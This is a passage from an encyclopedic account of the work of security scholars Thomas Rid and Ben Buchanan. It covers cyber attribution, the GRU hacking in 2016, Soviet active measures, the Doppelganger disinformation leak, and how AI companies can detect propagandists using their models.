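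Goldsmith's argument is strongest for evidence from a spy or a tapped line, which an agency may be unable to publish without losing the source. But it leaves nobody outside the government able to check an accusation. The sceptical superiors and second teams in the Q Model all work for the accuser. If states decide for themselves when attribution is good enough, publication is the main safeguard against error, and it matters more to Rid and Buchanan's thesis than they acknowledged.

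Their confidence that attackers cannot count on anonymity also rests on a skewed sample. Nearly all their examples came from company reports about operations that somebody had detected. They admitted that the most convincing published evidence usually came from an attacker's mistake. They wrote that the perfect cyber attack is as elusive as the perfect crime, but a perfect attack would not have appeared in those reports. They were more cautious about the future, warning that states might stop fearing exposure if it had no real consequences.

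*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) reached the people it was about. Motohiro Tsuchiya translated it for a Japanese strategic studies journal in 2016, and a government-affiliated body in Beijing produced a Chinese version. Rid and Buchanan's page for the article also lists briefings at the Pentagon and at a PLA workshop in Beijing. The Chinese interest is easy to understand, since the article explains in some detail how investigators had identified Chinese officers. Richard Bejtlich, FireEye's chief security strategist, mentioned the article before the House intelligence committee in Washington, but he was not a detached reader, since Rid and Buchanan had thanked him in it for his help. None of this shows that an agency changed its methods.

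### Ben Buchanan

Buchanan came to King's on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain, after two degrees at Georgetown University in Washington. The 2014 article describes him as a PhD candidate in War Studies but does not name his supervisor, who may or may not have been Rid. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, and McGee (2018) introduced him in *The Intersection of New Technology and International Security* as a new member of Georgetown's faculty. In his first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), which Rid endorsed, Buchanan argued that states break into one another's networks partly for defence, but that the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, so both sides become more afraid. In Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), the political scientist Nina Kollars objected that it is often unclear whether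 a state ordered an attack, encouraged it or merely benefited. Joseph Nye's introduction mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the PLA from nine to five and then for themselves. Kollars's objection also applies to the Q Model, because a photograph can place a hacker in a military building without showing who ordered a particular break-in.

Buchanan published two more books, *The Hacker and the State* (2020) and *The New Fire* (2022), according to AbeBooks' *Ben Buchanan*. From 2021 to 2025 he worked in the Biden White House, first on technology at the National Security Council and later as special adviser on AI. In Schneider's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan recalls that he turned to AI around 2015 because he expected it to have a broader impact than cyber operations. He came to believe that computing power would be central to competition in AI, and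 he helped design the 2022 controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He is now Dmitri Alperovitch Assistant Professor at SAIS, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. He and Rid had interviewed Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, for their article.

### Hype and hidden websites

Rid wrote two shorter pieces in these years about how people argue over security technology. *OMG Cyber! Thirteen Reasons Why Hype Makes for Bad Policy*, written with Robert M. Lee and published in November 2014, extended his case against the language of cyber war to the money behind it. The Pentagon was cutting most of its budget, but spending on cyber security kept growing. According to Quartz's summary of the argument in *Worrying about cyberwar is making countries less safe*, this rewarded officials for encouraging worry, which brought in funds and protected them. Lee was a serving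 cyber-warfare officer in the US Air Force, so he was well placed to make this argument. A growing budget does not in itself prove exaggeration, and the Sony break-in soon showed that the threat to companies was real. But Quartz also found an American website announcing that the first cyber war was under way, the sort of claim Lee and Rid had complained about.

The second piece concerned encryption, which protects people who bank online as well as criminals and spies. In *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, Moore and Rid (2016) looked for a position between officials who wanted access to everything and activists who would not discuss abuse. Rid and Daniel Moore, a doctoral student in War Studies, tested Tor, free software that sends internet traffic through a series of relays under layers of encryption, so that a website cannot tell who is visiting it. Tor also offers "hidden services", which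 conceal who runs a website and where. They defended anonymous browsing but argued that hidden services might do more harm than good.

To find out what hidden websites contained, Moore used a crawler, a program that starts from a list of addresses and follows the links it finds. Motherboard's *Study Claims Dark Web Sites Are Most Commonly Used for Crime* describes the procedure. The crawler began with two public search engines for hidden sites, tried each site several times in case it was offline, and copied up to 100 pages from it. Google's software translated text that was not in English. Moore sorted 600 documents by hand into categories such as drugs and finance, and used them to train an algorithm to classify the rest. He then checked 50 sites at random and found two in the wrong category.

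In five weeks the crawler found 5,205 live websites. Almost half had no content or fewer than 50 words, which left 2,723 that the algorithm could classify. Of these, 1,547 held illicit material, which is 57 per cent of the classified sites and 30 per cent of all the live sites.

Defenders of Tor attacked both the sample and the inference. Kate Krauss, the Tor Project's spokesperson, told Motherboard that the conclusions about the value of hidden services went beyond what the research had tested. The project counted about 35,000 hidden addresses at the time, though some were chat servers or other services that are not websites. *Empirical analysis of Tor Hidden Services* found around 45,000 services present at any one time, using a large number of Tor servers run for six months to see addresses that no public index lists. Moore replied that he and Rid had made no claim about all of Tor and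 had looked only at what an ordinary user could reach. This is a fair answer about the sample, but people who want privacy, for lawful purposes or not, have good reason to stay out of a public index.

Ungothep (2016), in *Fwd*, a scornful message to Tor's mailing list, complained that the scheme had ten illicit categories and only one for everything else. But a lawful site counts as lawful whichever category it falls into. Readers of Schneier (2016) had a better objection, that the study counted sites, not users, and that one criminal might run many sites. Mascherari Press' *OnionScan Report April 2016* (2016) supports them. It describes groups of near-identical sites, including sets of shops selling marijuana or stolen PayPal accounts, and found evidence that a single administrator ran all of one group.

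Moore and Rid's figures show that most of the publicly listed sites with enough text to classify involved crime. They cannot show whether hidden services do more harm than good, because a site that protects a dissident counts the same as another marijuana shop. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that hidden services carry only about 3 to 6 per cent of Tor's traffic. The reader meant this in Tor's defence, but it also helps Moore and Rid's argument, since it suggests that Tor could drop hidden services and keep most of its use.

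## Disinformation research and the professorship at Johns Hopkins SAIS

Rid left King's for SAIS in 2016 or 2017; sources differ on the year. His website, ridt.co, dates his departure from King's to 2016. But the Senate Intelligence Committee's biography of him for a hearing on 30 March 2017 describes him as still teaching at King's and living in London, and he gave the same post in his written statement. He was professor of strategic studies at SAIS by 19 November 2017, when Garcia-Navarro (2017) interviewed him for the American radio network NPR in *Examining Russian Disinformation*. He most likely took up the chair between the hearing and the interview.

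Rid already knew the school from his earlier fellowship. While he was at King's, his publisher Hurst listed him as a non-resident fellow of the school's Center for Transatlantic Relations. In its announcement, preserved on LittleSis, SAIS highlighted a cyber security course he had developed at King's to connect the technical and political debates.

### The 2016 election

On 20 October 2016, less than three weeks before the American presidential election, *Esquire* published Rid's article "How Russia Pulled Off the Biggest Election Hack in U.S. History". Hackers had copied emails from the Democratic National Committee and from people around the Democratic candidate, Hillary Clinton. The emails then appeared on WikiLeaks and other websites. Rid blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Disinformation* (Rid, 2017), his written statement to the Senate committee the following March,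 gave the evidence in more detail.

The hackers mostly used phishing. They sent emails that imitated Google's security warnings and led to a false login page, which captured the victim's password. The page for John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, already showed his photograph and address. The hackers accidentally exposed a large sample of the links they had sent between March 2015 and May 2016, and the security company SecureWorks gave Rid the full set. The set contained about 19,300 links aimed at about 6,730 people. At first the targets were mainly officers, diplomats and critics of the Kremlin, whose emails any military intelligence agency might want to read.

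In March 2016 the hackers turned to American politics. Within a month they sent 214 emails to at least 109 members of Clinton's campaign staff, who clicked on the links 36 times. Rid estimated that about one click in seven gave the hackers an account. They also sent 16 emails to DNC staff, three of whom clicked on the links on 6 April. On 19 April somebody registered DCLeaks.com, which later published stolen files. All of the site's 13 named victims except the financier George Soros appear in the SecureWorks sample.

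Rid compared the DNC break-in to a burglary by people who had used the same equipment elsewhere. The malware was their listening device, and it matched malware from many earlier Russian intrusions. The servers that controlled it were the getaway car, and the hackers had already used them against the German parliament. They had also reused encryption keys across at least 75 other infections, which Rid considered as telling as a fingerprint. In June 2016 "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone hacker, mistakenly revealed a connection to DCLeaks, another of the operation's public fronts, by offering a news site a password to unpublished files there.

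All this is strong evidence that one group carried out the break-ins and the leaks, but it does not show who employed the group. Rid and Buchanan had called identifying the employer the hardest step. Rid relied on the American, British and German intelligence services for this step, and all of them attributed the group to the GRU. In July 2018 the American special counsel Robert Mueller charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking and leaking and named their units, which supported Rid's conclusion in much more detail.

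Rid's explanation of the motive was weaker. He suggested to Garcia-Navarro that the Kremlin was retaliating for the Panama Papers, leaked financial records that exposed the offshore accounts of Vladimir Putin's friends. The first stories appeared on 3 April 2016, Putin mentioned them four days later, and preparations for the email leaks began five days after that. But by Rid's own dates the GRU had been attacking Clinton's staff since 10 March, so the Panama Papers cannot explain the decision to steal the emails, though they might explain a decision to publish them.

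Much of the Senate statement concerned people who helped without knowing it. Soviet bloc officers called them "unwitting agents", and a sincere peace activist of the 1980s could be one. Rid named as unwitting agents WikiLeaks, Twitter and the journalists who mined the stolen emails while ignoring where they came from. During the Cold War, he argued, officers had to forge letters and win a reporter's trust, but in 2016 they could dump files online and let American reporters find the stories. He said at the hearing that because the victims had done so much of the work, the operation looked more sophisticated in hindsight than it was, and Americans risked overestimating Russia. He recommended that campaigns be legally required to use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

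### *Active Measures*

Rid told the Senate that nobody could understand these operations without knowing their Cold War predecessors. He defined active measures, a Soviet term, as covert or semi-covert intelligence operations to shape an adversary's political decisions. They almost always hide or falsify their source, but the content may be genuine. The usual method is to widen an existing division in a society, so a polarised country is an easier target.

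His book *Active Measures* (2020) covers a century of active measures. He stresses that they are the planned output of bureaucracies, as distinct from the lies that politicians tell on their own account. He divides the history into four waves. The first came between the world wars, before the practice had a settled name. In the second, after 1945, American intelligence took the lead and called its mixture of leaks, forgeries and subversion "political warfare". The Soviet bloc dominated the third, from the late 1970s, with large, well-funded departments. The fourth came with the internet and peaked in the mid-2010s, when the work became faster and cheaper and needed less skill.

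The second wave is the main change from Rid's Senate statement, which dealt almost entirely with Moscow and its allies. Rid said in that statement that active measures grew into a major part of Soviet bloc intelligence by the mid-1960s, slackened in the early 1970s, peaked in the mid-1980s and largely stopped in the 1990s.

In interviews, Rid liked to use the rumour that the United States had created AIDS as an example of disinformation. In July 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper friendly to Moscow, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, that blamed American military research for the disease. Few people noticed it, but in October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* revived the story, citing *Patriot* as its source. Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, then added a scientific-sounding claim that the virus came from an army laboratory at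 Fort Detrick in Maryland. Newspapers in dozens of countries repeated the claim, and Rid told NPR in 2017 that he thought some people still believed it.

The KGB used the same approach more crudely before the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles, when it sent African athletes racist threats in the name of the Ku Klux Klan. Both operations exploited a real history of American racism, which makes their effect hard to measure. Some Americans came to suspect that the virus was man-made without Soviet influence, so nobody can say how much of the belief the KGB caused.

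The scale of the practice is uncertain too. Rid told the Senate that the Soviet bloc had run more than 10,000 such operations during the Cold War. He cites an interview with Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer, and Bittman's 1972 book for that figure. Bittman was an excellent source on how the work was done, but he defected in 1968 and could not have counted the operations of the 1980s from the inside.

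### The laptop column

On 14 October 2020 the *New York Post* began publishing emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic candidate Joe Biden, had apparently left at a repair shop in Delaware. President Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani had given the newspaper the material. Five days later Rid discussed the story on a podcast from Lawfare, a website on law and national security, as Patja, Jurecic and colleagues (2020) record in *An October Surprise from the New York Post*. On 24 October he published a column in the *Washington Post* under a headline that called it a trap to insist that the laptop was fake or to insist that it was real.

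Rid advised treating the leaks as the work of a foreign spy agency, "even if they probably aren't". He doubted that they were because he thought a competent Russian agency that had gone to so much trouble would have found or forged something more damaging than these "unremarkable" emails.

Conservative critics attacked the column. The Daily Wire's *WaPo ‘Perspective’: Hunter Biden Leaks Should Be Treated As ‘Foreign Intelligence Operation’* complained that Rid had praised Facebook and Twitter for restricting the story and had left out the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia that had misled many reporters. It also wrongly claimed that Rid wanted people to treat the emails as fakes, though his headline had warned against doing so. The journalist Glenn Greenwald called him a "Russia fanatic" and argued that there had never been any evidence of Russian involvement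 and that there was plenty of evidence the documents were genuine.

Later examinations partly supported both sides. According to Brit Hume of Fox News, analysts verified thousands of the emails using cryptographic signatures from Google and other companies. But two experts who examined a copy of the drive for the *Washington Post* found that other people had added files to it, both before and after the first stories. As the blog emptywheel points out, this made it impossible to say what was on the laptop when it reached the shop.

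Editors should check the origin of any anonymous leak and authenticate each file, and Rid's advice makes sense if it means that. But they can do so without supposing a foreign plot. Ten days before an election, Rid asked the public to suppose one that he himself thought unlikely, which encouraged a suspicion he had no evidence for. In a later podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), he instead emphasized that the press in a democracy has to cover a leak if it is authentic and newsworthy, even when it knows that a foreign intelligence agency is the source.

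### The Alperovitch Institute

In October 2021 SAIS launched the Alperovitch Institute for Cybersecurity Studies with Rid as its director. It is named after CrowdStrike's Dmitri Alperovitch, who announced it with the school and Maureen Hinman, with whom he had founded a Washington policy group. According to the launch announcement on PRWeb (2021), they planned a master's programme from September 2022 for full-time and part-time students, an endowed doctoral programme, and a short course for executives, congressional staff and senior officers. Alperovitch argued that America's cyber problems were fundamentally geopolitical, so people had to study the adversaries as well as improve defences. Rid had taken this approach since his time at King's.

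The Hill's *Johns Hopkins to launch degree program in cybersecurity and policy* reports that CrowdStrike was the first company to blame the Russian government for the DNC break-in. The connection is relevant because Rid had endorsed that conclusion before the Senate, but it does little to discredit his testimony, which he gave four years earlier and based largely on data from SecureWorks, a CrowdStrike competitor. Alperovitch had also left CrowdStrike before the launch.

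Rid is still a professor at SAIS in 2026, though it is less clear whether he still runs the institute. Lawfare's biography calls him its "founding director", which could describe a current or former director, since Rid's website used the same phrase within a year of the launch, alongside a notice of his fellowship at the Library of Congress from April to July 2022. His recent research has gone further into the history of espionage. At the security conference LABScon in 2025, he gave a talk on the interception of communications called "MERION ZETA. Tales from the Golden Age of Signals Intelligence", which the organisers offered only to people attending in person.

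### Doppelganger

In the summer of 2022 a Russian campaign began copying the websites of well-known newspapers, including *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and the *Washington Post*. Each copy had a slightly altered address and one planted article that served Russian interests, while the other links led to the real newspaper. The campaign's staff then posted comments on social media to draw readers to the copies. Researchers exposed the campaign almost at once and named it Doppelganger. It continued and grew, which puzzled Rid, because exposure used to end an active measure.

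In August 2024 an anonymous source gave the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian news site Delfi some 3,000 documents (about 2.4 gigabytes) from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor behind the campaign. A journalist working with the German paper asked Rid for historical context, and he gained access to the material. He published his findings in *Foreign Affairs* as "The Lies Russia Tells Itself" (2024) and explained them to Lawfare editor Quinta Jurecic that October.

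The agency had a little over 100 staff, 20 to 25 of whom monitored the press and social media in the target countries for existing disputes. In Germany, for instance, the agency tried to blame Ukrainian refugees for the cost of heating. The files also record meetings with officials of Putin's presidential administration, who paid for the work. Rid concluded that these officials were the agency's most important audience, as clients are for any company.

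The agency collected its own bad press to impress them. One spreadsheet listed 163 reports about its work. Staff translated Western coverage into Russian, sometimes redrawing the newspapers' logos in Russian. In some of its own reports, the agency boasted of being exposed before giving any figures for what it had done. A promotional video for the Kremlin mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelganger in its first sentence. Rid therefore argued that the campaign's biggest boost came from anxious Western coverage, which made it look powerful and helped it get money.

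The files support the claim about money better than the claim about influence. They show what the agency thought would please its client, but a press report about a fake website doesn't mean that anyone believed the website. Rid acknowledges that he could not separate the agency's effect from that of the arguments it amplified, which Americans and Germans were already having. The agency also claimed credit so carelessly that he would not accept its own reports as proof of what it had done. He found a similar pattern in the Cold War, when officers exaggerated their results to win budgets and promotions and later admitted it.

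He illustrated the problem for Jurecic with the two Russian operations of 2016. If nobody had exposed either one, the GRU could still have pointed to the headlines about Podesta's emails as proof of success. The Internet Research Agency, a company that ran false social media accounts, would have had only unimpressive engagement figures to show. The Social Design Agency's figures were a little better, but it did not try to fool journalists, who had been the main target in the Cold War. It copied their newspapers and had to find its own readers, but found very few.

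It is also unclear who leaked the files. They overlapped with exhibits in an FBI affidavit of September 2024, and somebody seemed to have removed the details of American victims. Rid said one would expect this if American intelligence had leaked them, but he called it speculation, since the agency whose files leaked had poor security and others could easily have broken in. If American intelligence was the source, the affidavit is not fully independent confirmation of the leak, because both could come from the same government.

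Rid thought that both too little and too much exposure of such campaigns helped the adversary. In his view, news of small operations should reach only the specialists who can shut them down, and a campaign should make the front page only if it is a serious risk to somebody. He preferred exposure that took away servers and accounts, as the American Justice Department had done with Doppelganger's websites. He had made a similar case earlier in 2024 with Olga Belogolova, Lee Foster and Gavin Wilde in "Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat". Reporters wrote to thank them for an article they could show editors who kept demanding the next big disinformation story.

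Jurecic saw a difficulty with leaving these choices to experts, because the public has to trust them to decide what it should hear about, and distrust of such people is part of why disinformation works. Rid shared the worry and thought the exaggeration had made it worse. He said coverage of Russian interference from 2017 to 2019 led many Americans to believe that Russia had installed Trump as president, when in fact Trump "won in 2016 fair and square". This is compatible with his *Esquire* article, since Russia could have carried out a large operation without deciding the election, but far fewer people made that distinction at the time.

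### Language models

Rid brought large language models into his teaching within a year of ChatGPT's release. Humphries reports in *ChatGPT at SAIS*, an article for the school's student newspaper, that Rid's Foundations of Cybersecurity class in 2023 explored how ChatGPT and Claude could help students fill gaps in their technical knowledge. That suited a school of international affairs, where many students arrive without a technical background. At a university briefing on 19 September 2023, Rid called ChatGPT a "superpower" in the classroom that people could use for good or bad.

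Rid was less impressed by the Doppelganger campaign's use of AI. The Justice Department had emphasised it, but in October 2024 he said he had found only one example in the leaked files. In a June 2023 memo, somebody told staff to run memes through AI tools in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky, to make them more artistic rather than to pass them off as real. Rid assumed that staff had also used AI for some of their text, which is much harder to prove. But the mistakes and irregular delays in their posting logs convinced him that people were doing most of the work.

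A passage in a new OpenAI report excited him more. The company had observed hackers and propagandists using its models during their operations to speed up internal work. Rid concluded that AI companies could now watch adversaries prepare, and could link activities that no outsider would have connected. He urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hire experienced investigators and give them the resources for this work.

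In August 2024, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation was using to write articles and social media comments about the American election.

But each company sees only its own users. Rid told Jurecic that OpenAI could check a suspicious text against its logs, but not if the text came from a competitor's model such as Claude. Outsiders cannot see any of these logs, so they mostly have to rely on a company's account of how propagandists used its models.
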